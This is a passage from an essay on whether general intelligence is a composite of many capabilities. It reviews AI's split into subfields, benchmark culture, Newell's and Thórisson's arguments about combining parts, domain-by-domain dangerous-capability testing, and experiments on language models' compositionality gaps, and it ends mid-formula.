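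The composite view doesn't need an exact number of functions, because the first premise is true if there are clearly more than two on any sensible count. But a reductionist can always shorten the list by using broader words. "Learning" could cover acquiring facts, skills, habits and goals, and "search" could cover planning, reasoning and trying to remember a name. A broad category is useful only if we learn something new about its members by grouping them. Newell and Simon's "search" meets this test because it predicts that all these activities become harder as the number of options grows. It doesn't explain why Molaison could repeat digits but not remember breakfast.

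### One cause and many parts

Even if all three premises are true, a reductionist can still say that one simple process produced all the parts. A human body starts as one cell, which grows a heart, a liver and a brain by dividing and specialising. The heart and liver are still distinct, but anyone who could make the first cell wouldn't have to make either organ. This is the most serious objection to the composite view, because it is consistent with the whole argument and still leaves AI researchers with only one thing to build.

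Experiments with neural networks support this argument. In *Task Representations in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Many Cognitive Tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues used one learning procedure to train one network on 20 simple tasks involving memory, categories and decisions. Although nobody divided the network into parts, it developed clusters of units that specialised in different processes, and several tasks that needed the same process used the same cluster. AlphaGo Zero supports the argument in another way, because it combined search with a network that learned from the results of its searches.

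Supporters of the composite view can accept all of this. Yudkowsky himself held that natural selection, a simple process, produced the complicated human mind. The composite view is then true of the finished system, and reduction by mechanism may be true of how it came about. The learning procedure is also only part of the cause. Yang and colleagues' network specialised in 20 tasks because they trained it on 20 tasks, just as next-token prediction produces many capabilities only when the text is varied. If the tasks had all required the same process, different clusters would have had nothing to specialise in.

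### Specialised and shared structure inside language models

Researchers can check whether this happens on a large scale in language models, because they can switch off any part of a model. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models sentences and meaningless strings, and picked out the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Switching off these units made the models much worse at language tests, but switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for units that specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people, but found them in only some of the models.

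In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates roughly how big the answer is while another works out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. The model combines the two to get 95. It uses some of the same parts to work out a date in a text that contains no explicit sum. When it finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it uses many parts that the three languages share and others that are specific to each language.

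These models seem to have both specialised and shared structure. This is evidence against the view that their capabilities are independent, and also against the view that one uniform process does everything at the level where we can trace the steps. But all of this structure came from training on only a few objectives. The findings therefore support the composite view of the finished model and the reductionist view of how its structure arose.

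The most recent work concerns how the parts might share information. In the 1980s the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has a global workspace. Many specialised processes run at the same time, but only a little information can enter the workspace, where it becomes available to all of them. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues took up this idea for language models. Such a workspace would support the composite view, especially its third premise, because a workspace is useful only if there are specialised processes to connect. A reductionist could reply that the workspace is what makes a model generally intelligent. We can distinguish these claims by blocking the workspace. If simple recall and grammar survive while tasks that combine several steps fail, the workspace is necessary for general competence, but other processes handle recall and grammar.

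### A list of necessary constraints

In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, tries to identify the capacities necessary for general intelligence. He draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He started with 30 candidates and reduced them to 23 "constraints", including causal reasoning, embodiment, curiosity and participation in institutions. To stay on the list, a constraint had to be necessary for any general intelligence, independent of the others, specific to its own level of description, and supported by at least two fields of research.

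Bakshi's main claim is that none of the 23 constraints reduces to another, so no single advance in AI design can produce general intelligence. He bases this on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that economics doesn't reduce to physics. Money can consist of coins, notes or entries in a bank's records, so it has no physical definition. That seems right, but one printing press can still produce a great deal of money. In the same way, one training procedure might improve both causal reasoning and the understanding of other people's incentives, even if we can't define either in terms of the other. Bakshi's argument shows at most that the constraints are distinct, which people who raise the objection about a simple cause already accept.

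To his credit, he states what would prove him wrong. His first prediction is that progress in symbol grounding (connecting words to the things they refer to) will not carry over to causal reasoning. He would give it up if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of models tested within a year. That could easily happen, since the median correlation between the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared was 0.73. But a high correlation wouldn't show that progress in one had carried over to the other, because companies may be improving both separately. To check, researchers would have to train a model on grounding alone and see whether its causal reasoning improved.

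Bakshi also gives a real case in which progress failed to carry over. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark in December 2024. When a harder version came out in March 2025, models of the same kind scored between a few per cent and about 20%, and the best entry in that year's competition reached about 24%. This was a fair example at the time, but by July 2026 the best models scored above 90% on the harder version. The failure lasted little more than a year, so it is weak evidence for a permanent barrier between different kinds of ability.

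The list also doesn't clearly meet its own first rule. Bakshi says that every entry is necessary for general intelligence, but he leaves open whether curiosity, a continuous identity and learning in layers are. He also admits that the case for embodiment and social intelligence is weaker than the case for causal reasoning, since humans are the only example of general intelligence he has. For causal reasoning, we can name a class of tasks that a system without it would get wrong. For example, it might notice that people who take a medicine are ill more often than people who don't, and advise everyone to stop taking it. It is much harder to name a class of tasks that a system would have to fail because it had no continuous identity.

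## Why AI research studies capabilities one at a time

For most of AI's history, the typical researcher has worked on one capability, such as vision, language, or planning, and left combining it with others for later. Some researchers do study many capabilities together, as we might expect if general intelligence depends on how those capabilities interact.

### How the field divided

In June 1996 eighteen researchers, including Doyle and Dean, met at MIT to take stock of AI. Their report, *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into ten overlapping areas. Six were close to single capabilities: representing knowledge, learning, planning, language, vision, and movement. Three others were systems of several agents, models of human thinking, and mathematical foundations. The remaining area, autonomous agents and robots, focused on integrating the rest, so combining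 capabilities had become a speciality of its own. The group thought AI had made substantial progress by isolating parts of intelligent behaviour, and that much research at the time was trying to reassemble them.

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, noticed that the broad abilities in hierarchies like Carroll's "seem to correspond to subfields in AI". For example, visual processing resembles computer vision, and reading and writing resemble language processing. The match is loose, since psychologists also list short-term memory and processing speed, which never became major fields of AI, probably because computers were already good at both. The psychologists' abilities and the AI subfields may both come partly from everyday ideas about the mind, so their resemblance is weak evidence that intelligence really divides this way.

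Early researchers simplified the world as well. They used micro-worlds, which are artificial settings with a few kinds of object and known rules. The most famous was the blocks world, a table with some toy blocks on it. Around 1970, Patrick Winston at MIT wrote a program that learned from examples what an arch of blocks was. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to typed English and could explain why it had moved them. SHRDLU combined language, planning and memory, but only in the blocks world. The later subfields mostly tried one capability on more realistic material.

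Even in a micro-world, the number of possible arrangements grows quickly as objects are added. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, if we count only which block is on top of which, but ten can be arranged in about 59 million. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI based on archives and 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) attribute the failure of many early programs on larger problems to this kind of growth, together with slow computers.

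### Problems small enough to solve

Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect that complicated systems can be divided into manageable parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers call often, and when a watchmaker stops to answer the phone, whatever he is assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so after every call he has to start over. Hora assembles stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so after a call he has to redo only the unit he was working on.

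Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a call in only about 43 of every million attempts (0.99^1,000), and on average he has to add a part 2.3 million times for each watch he finishes. Hora has 111 units to assemble, but he finishes about 90% of them at the first attempt (0.99^10) and needs only about 1,170 additions per watch. He is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's own, rougher estimate was 4,000.)

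Simon expected evolution to produce structures like Hora's, and many of them to be nearly decomposable. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts within each unit affect one another strongly, but different units affect one another only weakly. He gave the example of a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls but are divided inside by thin partitions. Suppose temperature differences halve every ten minutes within a room and every ten hours between rooms. After an hour, differences within a room have shrunk to 1/64 of their original size, while differences between rooms have shrunk by only 7%. Someone who wants to know what happens in one room during that hour can ignore the others. Over a week, she can treat each room as having a single temperature.

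The watchmaker example is a good argument for building a complicated thing in stages, but it doesn't show that we can study the stages separately. The units of a finished watch are tightly coupled, so removing one gear stops the watch. Separate study works only if the coupling is weak, as it is between the rooms. Nobody knows how weak it is between the parts of intelligence. Henry Molaison's amnesia suggests that short-term and long-term memory are only weakly coupled, but AlphaGo Zero's network played far worse without its search.

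AI researchers began studying capabilities one at a time without first settling whether intelligence reduces to one or two of them. According to *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, the field's original goal was to build whole minds, but most researchers turned to more "manageable" goals as they discovered how difficult that was. The three wanted the field to return to the original goal. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, Thórisson also complained that the field had divided the problem without much guidance from science or theory.

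### Changing one thing at a time

Studying capabilities one at a time also requires fewer experiments. Suppose a household robot has ten components, such as a camera system, a memory and a planner, and an engineer has an old and a new version of each. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, and testing them all at one a day would take almost three years. Testing the robot with all the old versions, and then with one new version at a time, would take 11 days.

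The 11-day experiment can't detect interactions between components. Suppose the old robot completes half its errands. Adding only the new memory makes no difference because the old planner doesn't use the extra information, and adding only the new planner makes no difference because the old memory doesn't supply it. With both, the robot completes 80% of its errands, but after 11 days the engineer would conclude that neither is worth having. Testing every pair of new versions as well would reveal the improvement, but would take 45 more runs, or 56 in all. She would still miss an improvement that required three new components together.

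Researchers often work in the other direction and remove one component at a time from a finished system, a method known as ablation. This can also mislead them, because if either of two components can do a job, removing only one changes nothing, and each looks useless.

Statisticians have designed experiments that vary several factors at once with far fewer than 1,024 runs. But these designs save runs by assuming that complicated interactions are small, which is close to assuming that the system is nearly decomposable. Researchers studying large AI models are strongly tempted to make this assumption because a single run may mean training a model at a cost of millions of dollars, so even 11 runs can be too many.

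### The common task method

Until the 1980s, AI researchers had few agreed ways to tell whether a new program was an advance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the main American funder and gave a few universities large grants with few conditions. According to a history quoted by Koch and Peterson, managers in one DARPA programme judged their grant holders by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

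In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, proposed contests instead. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first in 1987, for speech recognition. Researchers call this the common task method, and it has five steps:

1. The organiser chooses a specific task, such as transcribing recorded sentences.
2. The organiser collects recordings with correct transcripts, gives some to the competitors and keeps the rest secret.
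3. Each team uses the public recordings to build a system.
4. A referee tests every system on the secret recordings. If a system gets five words wrong and leaves out five others in a 100-word passage, its error rate is 10%.
5. The organiser announces the scores, and the teams explain their methods so that everyone can build on the best one.

Koch and Peterson report that in the first contest, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon University's system of hand-written rules. The statistical model won decisively a year later, when five more teams took part. Many linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and the contests did more to change minds than years of argument had.

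The method soon spread to machine translation and document search. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how it reached face recognition in 1993. Before then, few researchers had tested their programs on the same photographs, so nobody could compare the programs properly. A common test also made work faster, because researchers could check a new idea within an hour instead of waiting for results that came twice a year.

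A contest of this kind favours isolated capabilities because people can agree on a score more easily when the task is narrow. A speech recogniser, for example, can transcribe every word correctly without being able to interpret any of them. The system also doesn't have to identify which capability it needs. Hernández-Orallo points out that entrants in planning competitions never have to work out whether a problem calls for planning, because the organisers only give them planning problems. The household manager, by contrast, has to notice for herself that a guest's nut allergy means replanning dinner.

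Most benchmarks now share the same basic parts, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists as a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard. The best-known contest of this type was the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet failed to include the right category among its five guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team.

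Koch and Peterson note that AlexNet had nearly the same design as a 1989 network, but was much larger and was trained on graphics processors. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says many of his colleagues had looked down on neural networks. He thinks they might have taken many more years to change their minds without a striking result on a benchmark they all understood.

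Public benchmarks have a statistical weakness, because researchers can keep trying until something scores well. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors on a test of 10,000 images. The luckiest will score about 91%. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because statisticians advised locking test data away and researchers put it on the internet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured the effect by collecting new test images the same way ImageNet's had been collected. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images but stayed in nearly the same order, so the benchmark had overstated how good the models were but was a fairly reliable guide to which were better.

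### Theses, papers and products

A doctoral student has a few years to produce work that examiners can recognise as her own. She can develop a better method for finding the edges of objects in pictures in that time, but she can't build a complete mind. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, adds that most students came to AI from other subjects and had to learn it quickly, so they often read only what their supervisors read. As the field grew, researchers found it hard enough to keep up with their own area. They formed smaller communities with their own conferences and journals, and knew less and less about one another's work.

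Benchmarks then gave each community its own way to decide what to publish. Koch and Peterson found that beating the previous best score gradually became almost a requirement at the main machine learning conferences, though it did not guarantee acceptance. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, cites their argument that this makes small improvements to proven methods the safest career choice.

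It also changed what researchers reported. In the 1980s and 1990s, papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. A program that reaches 95% after 1,000 examples looks the same in such a table as one that needs a million, although on Chollet's definition the first would be far more intelligent.

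Koch and Peterson also counted methods in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Research on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013, just after AlexNet's win. Research on other approaches stayed roughly level, so its share fell as the field grew. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* explains this as a cycle. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large neural networks are good at. Because these networks are hard to interpret, researchers then have to rely even more on benchmarks to judge them.

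This is reasonable evidence that the field narrowed its methods, but less direct evidence that it isolated capabilities. The same neural networks spread through vision, speech and language, so the methods in these areas became more alike while the benchmarks stayed separate. It is also hard to tell how much of the change benchmarks caused, because cheap graphics processors and huge datasets arrived at about the same time, and Koch and Peterson give these a large role too.

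Koch, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna and Jacob Foster looked at datasets instead of methods in a 2021 study, which Koch discusses in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). They found that researchers working on the same task increasingly used the same few datasets. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses they counted. But researchers also often borrowed datasets made for other tasks, so the communities were not completely closed.

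Customers also wanted narrow products. Doyle and colleagues give examples from the 1990s, including neural networks that checked smear tests for signs of cancer, programs that looked for money laundering, and systems at AT&T that processed orders worth billions of dollars. A bank that wants a program to detect money laundering doesn't need it to do unrelated tasks. Hernández-Orallo thinks AI succeeded partly because its products did not need intelligence. Engineers could design each product for one job, which it then did more predictably than a person would.

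### Benchmarks of general ability

Some benchmark designers have tried to measure broader abilities. ImageNet's creators described it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the visual world. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in 2018, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has rooms for specific things, such as the Carrot Room.

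Raji and colleagues argue that the common task method suits jobs such as translation because we can check whether the test resembles the job. "Language understanding" isn't a particular job, so designers tend to build the test from whatever data they can easily get. Older benchmarks had a similar problem. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms from a public collection of datasets without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

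A small test can represent a much wider range of tasks if its tasks are chosen at random, just as pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions of voters by asking 1,000 chosen at random. But GLUE's designers didn't choose its tasks at random, and there is no complete list of language tasks to choose from. The high correlations between AI benchmarks are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show how models would do on tasks that designers leave out of every benchmark, perhaps because those tasks are hard to score.

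### General tools from narrow work

Research on single capabilities has produced some very general tools. The most important is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced for machine translation. On data from an annual translation contest, its English-to-German translations scored more than two points higher than the previous best on a 100-point scale.

Translation requires a program to connect words that are far apart. To translate "She put the letter in the drawer because it was confidential" into German, the program has to determine what "it" refers to, because the German pronoun would be *er* for the letter and *sie* for the drawer. Many earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time and had to carry information forward from each word to the next. For every word, a transformer calculates how relevant each of the other words is and combines information from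 them in those proportions. It could give "letter" a weight of 0.8 when processing "it", for example. A transformer can also do these calculations for all the words at once during training, which makes good use of graphics processors.

This procedure can be applied beyond translation. By the end of 2018, OpenAI and Google had both trained transformers on large amounts of ordinary text, and researchers later used them for images, proteins and robots. Nearly every leading language model is now based on the transformer, which its inventors built for one task and tested on a narrow benchmark.

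Games research has a similar record. Plaat's *Learning to Play* describes how researchers developed Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 to improve Go programs. Earlier programs tried to examine every move, which is impractical in Go. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples possible continuations at random and spends more time on the promising ones. Chemists have since used it to plan how to make new molecules.

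These cases show that narrow work can lead to general methods, but not how often it does, because people remember the transformer but forget the thousands of methods that raised one score slightly and then disappeared. The transformer also spread as a component rather than a capability. Image researchers adopted its way of combining information but had no use for its ability to translate German.

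### Separate training and tests for general models

Developers in 2026 now build each leading model as a single network that learns from text, computer code and usually images, instead of combining separate modules for vision, language and planning. Most of the network's capabilities develop together, so in that respect the description of AI as a set of isolated fields is out of date. Vision and language researchers might have had little to discuss in 1996, but today they would probably both start with a transformer.

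Developers still separate capabilities in the later stages of training. They build different practice environments, such as one where a model repairs software and earns reward if the program then passes its tests, and another where it has to find information on the web. According to DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, the company started with one general model and trained a separate specialist in each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then used the specialists' answers to train a single model for all six. This approach keeps the old advantages of small problems and clear scores, because an engineer can build and check a reward for one area without understanding the other five.

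Developers also test for dangerous capabilities by domain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar categories. In its August 2025 system card, a report on GPT-5's capabilities and risks, OpenAI treated the model's reasoning version as having reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry, as a precaution, but not in the other two domains. The ratings have changed with later models, but developers still assess each domain separately.

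One practical reason to study capabilities separately is that different risks need different responses. A company can respond to a biological risk by blocking certain questions about viruses, and to a cyber risk by giving only approved security professionals full access to the model. It couldn't choose between these responses using only a single score for overall danger.

But these domains are not single capabilities in the way that vision or planning is:

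| Domain | Example of a test | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Break into a practice computer network | Finding weaknesses, writing code, planning several steps ahead |
| Biology | Work out why a laboratory procedure failed | Specialist knowledge, causal reasoning |
| AI research | Reproduce the results of a published paper | Reading, programming, running experiments, correcting mistakes |

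Each test therefore measures several capabilities working together, at least within one domain. Some dangers also span domains. For example, a model would need both cyber and biological skills to steal a laboratory's unpublished data and use it to make a pathogen. It might pass every step of a break-in test and answer every question in a biology test correctly, yet lose track of what it was looking for once inside the laboratory's network. Or it might score just below the threshold in each domain and still manage the whole task. To find out whether it could, testers would have to give it the combined task in a safe simulation.

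## Whether results on separate capabilities add up

Studying capabilities one at a time makes sense if the results eventually fit together. Newell (1972), in *You Can’t Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, doubted that they would in psychology. He commented on all the papers at a symposium and admired them. He tried to combine them into one account of how the mind works, but couldn't.

### Twenty questions with nature

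Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating, including the moon illusion and people's ability to see how many dots are on a card without counting them. He also listed 24 either/or questions that psychologists used to explain them, such as whether people have one memory or two, and whether they learn gradually or all at once. He expected that thirty more years of the same work would produce about a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, but no theory of the mind.

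In the game of twenty questions, each good yes-or-no question halves the possibilities, so twenty questions can pick out one object from about a million (2^20). Newell thought psychology's questions never got settled, so the possibilities never halved. For example, people who hear a different series of sounds in each ear find it easier to report all the sounds from one ear and then all the sounds from the other than to report them in pairs. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, psychologists were still proposing new explanations.

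He blamed this partly on people's ability to do the same task by different methods, whose results experimenters often averaged. If ten people each learn the same fact suddenly, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on, their average score rises by ten percentage points per trial, which makes the learning look gradual.

Psychologists also left out what Newell called the control structure, which determines what mental operations happen and when. Someone who knows that a computer can add, compare and store numbers still doesn't know what program it is running. Similarly, a psychologist who has measured a person's memory and perception separately can still invent many accounts of how the person combines them to do a task.

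Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the task in an experiment. They could study every aspect of one complex task, such as chess. Or they could write a single program that performs many different tasks, perhaps a whole intelligence test.

One of his examples shows how separate experiments can be useful. Donald Dansereau wanted to explain how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. He built a model of the whole process, then ran small experiments to measure the time each part took. He put those measurements into the model instead of adjusting the model until it fitted. The small experiments added up because he used a model of the whole task to decide what to measure.

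Herbert Simon replied at a later symposium that there is a way to win the game. He thought a general theory could emerge from many programs that each simulated one kind of behaviour. His 1974 paper *How Big Is a Chunk?* gives some support to this optimism. Simon could repeat about seven unrelated words, but only about four familiar two-word phrases. This suggests that short-term memory holds a limited number of familiar units, or chunks, of varying length. Chunks also helped explain how long people take to memorise a list.

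Researchers can measure a chunk in one experiment and use it in another, which is harder with a yes-or-no answer. Simon therefore had a good case that separate results can accumulate. But knowing how many chunks people can hold doesn't tell us which method they will use on a new task, so it leaves Newell's problem of control unsolved.

Psychologists have mostly not followed Newell's advice. *Allen Newell's program of research* (Gobet, 2017) reviewed a collection of papers about people playing video games. Only two of the papers used computer models, and none proposed a model that could account for human performance on several tasks.

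Newell exempted AI from this complaint. He thought its results were accumulating, because new programs did everything their predecessors had done and more. He gave Winograd's language program, SHRDLU, as an example. But language programs can improve for decades without anyone finding out how to connect them to vision programs.

### How tightly the parts are coupled

In 2007 Thórisson argued that this was a serious problem for AI too. He called the connections between a system's components couplings, and classified them in two ways. A coupling is rigid if a change in one component always produces a proportional change in the other, and loose if the effect is small, delayed or erratic. It is rich if a lot of information passes between the components, and simple if little does.

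| | Simple coupling | Rich coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The pedals and front gear of a bicycle, which turn together | A camera and a screen showing its live picture |
| Loose | A thermostat and a room that warms up slowly | Two friends who write each other long letters |

He argued that many of a mind's components are rigidly and richly coupled, and that nobody can understand one component of such a system without knowing something about the others. He concluded that a model of one small part of a mind, studied in isolation, would be incorrect as well as incomplete.

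The first premise is probably true of some components, but Thórisson did not measure any couplings, and he accepted that some couplings in a mind are loose. For instance, Henry Molaison's amnesia left his ability to repeat digits intact, so a researcher studying that ability could reasonably ignore the part of the brain he had lost.

The second premise is too strong. Without its usual nerve supply, a human heart beats about 100 times a minute, as transplanted hearts often do. A healthy adult's resting heart usually beats more slowly because one of the nerves slows it. Someone who had studied only isolated hearts would predict the wrong resting pulse for a healthy person. But she would be right about how the heart behaves without the nerve, and could correct her prediction after measuring the nerve's effect.

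A model of an isolated component can therefore be correct, but it becomes incorrect when we use it to predict how the component will behave in the whole system and ignore the couplings. Thórisson's argument is better as a warning about how much work it takes to account for them. Some of his own systems had more than 80 modules, and 80 modules form 3,160 pairs that might be coupled.

### Functions that affect everything else

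Some functions are especially hard to study separately or add to a system later. In *Holistic Intelligence*, Thórisson and Nivel call them transversal functions because they affect most of what an intelligent system does. Their three examples are attention, learning and a sense of time.

A household robot might have excellent separate programs for washing clothes, cooking and playing with the cat. If the cat jumps into the washing machine while the robot is cooking, the robot has to notice, judge that this matters more than the sauce, stop cooking and return before the sauce burns. An "attention module" could do this only if every other program could report what was happening, accept an interruption and save its place. An engineer who hadn't planned for this would have to change all the programs.

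The same is true of time. If the robot needs cash to pay a babysitter, it has to reach the bank before closing time. That deadline affects which route it takes, whether it finishes the washing-up first and how long it spends planning. The robot can read the time from a clock, but every part of it that makes decisions has to use that information.

Thórisson and Nivel make a good case that designers should plan for these functions from the start, but they don't show that designers must understand them first. Training a language model adjusts the whole network, so one learning process can affect vision, arithmetic and translation together. That provides much of the system-wide learning they wanted, although in most commercial models it stops before people start using them. Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, but it weighs the words in a text, which is not the same as deciding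 to rescue the cat. A language model usually gets today's date from the software around it, so its ability to track time depends partly on something engineers added.

### Attempts to put the pieces together

Several researchers urged the field to study whole systems again. In the late 1980s Rodney Brooks wanted to build "complete creatures" instead of isolated simulations of thinking. He began with a robot that could move around without hitting things, then added layers for wandering and exploring. Each layer connected sensing to action, so the robot was a working whole at every stage. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from people's offices. Building in layers avoided the problem of joining finished modules, but nobody extended the approach to holding a conversation.

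Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, argued that if intelligence comes from components that are not intelligent on their own, a field divided into specialities has no place to study how intelligence arises. As a practical remedy, Sloman proposed in the same year that researchers agree on detailed scenarios for a future machine, then work backwards to the steps needed to reach them. For example, before building a robot that can clear a table, they might need to build one that can tell whether a glass is full or empty. Researchers who disagreed about methods could still agree on the scenarios.

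Some integrated systems were impressive. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar, a general architecture for problem solving, memory and learning. In a 1997 military exercise, a program built with Soar flew hundreds of simulated aircraft missions. It could follow orders, communicate and change its plans, but its designers had written thousands of rules about flying. While at DARPA, Brachman helped start a large American programme on digital assistants. One of its projects, CALO, involved hundreds of researchers and led to the company that created Siri.

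Thórisson describes two later systems. One let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children, using vision, speech and gesture. The other was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, not to interrupt them or leave awkward pauses. So engineers could join many components by hand. But every component was essential, and many accepted data only in a particular format, so the systems could not reorganise themselves for a new kind of task. The radio host could learn when to speak, but it could not use the same learning process to improve its other abilities.

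### What joint training changed

The most general AI systems came from training single networks on broad data, not from connecting the best vision, language and planning programs of 2006. These networks developed their own internal connections between capabilities.

This refutes the claim that AI researchers had to understand how the parts of intelligence fit together before they could build something broadly capable. In 2007 Thórisson thought nobody had an algorithm that could grow such a system, so progress would depend mainly on people building models from handmade components. Language models are a clear counterexample. They fit better with the conclusion of his 2009 paper, that hand construction would not scale and AI systems would have to organise themselves. But he wanted systems that reorganised themselves while running, and a language model's basic architecture stays the same.

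The critics were also right that decades of separate results did not combine into a general system by themselves. Joint training avoided the problem of joining finished modules rather than solving it. Some separate work, such as the transformer, was still useful as a component for training a new system.

The problem of combining capabilities has also returned with language models. A model may have two skills but fail to use them together. Engineers also connect models to tools, memories and other software by hand, and the resulting system's performance depends on how well those connections work.

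### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system does each step correctly 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole task in about 60% of attempts (0.95^10). With fifty steps, this falls to about 8%. A system can therefore look reliable on tests of separate skills and still be unreliable on a long task that uses only those skills.

The errors may not be independent. If they all occur in a few confusing tasks, the system might fail every step in 5% of tasks and complete the other 95%. If no task contains more than one error, half the tasks will contain one, and the system will complete only the other half. A 95% score on individual steps is therefore compatible with completing anywhere from 50% to 95% of tasks.

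Correcting mistakes also changes the result. Suppose the system checks each step, catches 80% of its errors and retries once after each error it catches. Each step then succeeds about 98.8% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), and the ten-step task succeeds about 89% of the time. The system does much better on the whole task even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

All these figures assume that a step is as hard within a longer task as it is alone. It may be harder, because the system also has to choose the right skill and keep track of earlier results. Experiments on language models can separate this added difficulty from the simple accumulation of errors.

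### Whether models can combine the skills they have

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that required two facts. For example, to say who won a golf tournament in the year a singer was born, a model has to know the singer's birth year and that year's winner. When a model answered both simpler questions correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Press and colleagues called this rate the compositionality gap, and it was not clearly smaller for larger models.

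Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of question. A model might have to go from the song "Heartbreak Hotel" to Elvis Presley's birth year, or add 100 to a number and double the result. On four representative tasks with 100 examples each, the gap was:

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
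|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest and largest | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, smallest and largest | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better this time, and reasoning also helped. The models that did not reason first had to give the final answer immediately. This is a fair test of what they can do in one go, but a poor guide to how well they do when they can write down the singer's name first. These models are also more than a year old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

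Khandelwal and Pavlick also searched a small Llama model's internal activity for the intermediate answer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared along the way. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director. The model could answer correctly either way, so a task that looks to us like two skills may be a single learned association for the model.

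*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separate training more directly. One copy of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], giving [1, 2, 4, 3] because positions start from 0. Starting from that list, a sequence might delete the number at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both copies had the same number of training steps and earned reward only for a correct final answer. Both trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30.

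There were three kinds of combined task, each harder than the last:

1. Repeating one skill, such as inserting several numbers.
2. Switching between skills, such as insertion and deletion.
3. Following separate branches and combining their results later.

The copy that practised single operations got better at them but improved little on combined tasks, while the copy that practised sequences improved at both. The difference was largest on the third kind of task. Both copies performed its individual steps almost perfectly, but as the problems got longer, the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero accuracy on the whole task. The copy trained on sequences did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply.

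The second copy got more practice in the same number of training steps, because each sequence contains several operations. That may explain some of its advantage, but it is a poor explanation for the third kind of task, where the first copy had already mastered the individual operations.

He and colleagues give a more convincing explanation, which is that combined tasks create situations that rarely occur in separate practice. Suppose 2% of the practice questions involve using the result of one skill as the input to another, and a model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. It scores 98%. But if every real task includes one such handover, it fails every real task. They prove that

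chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε

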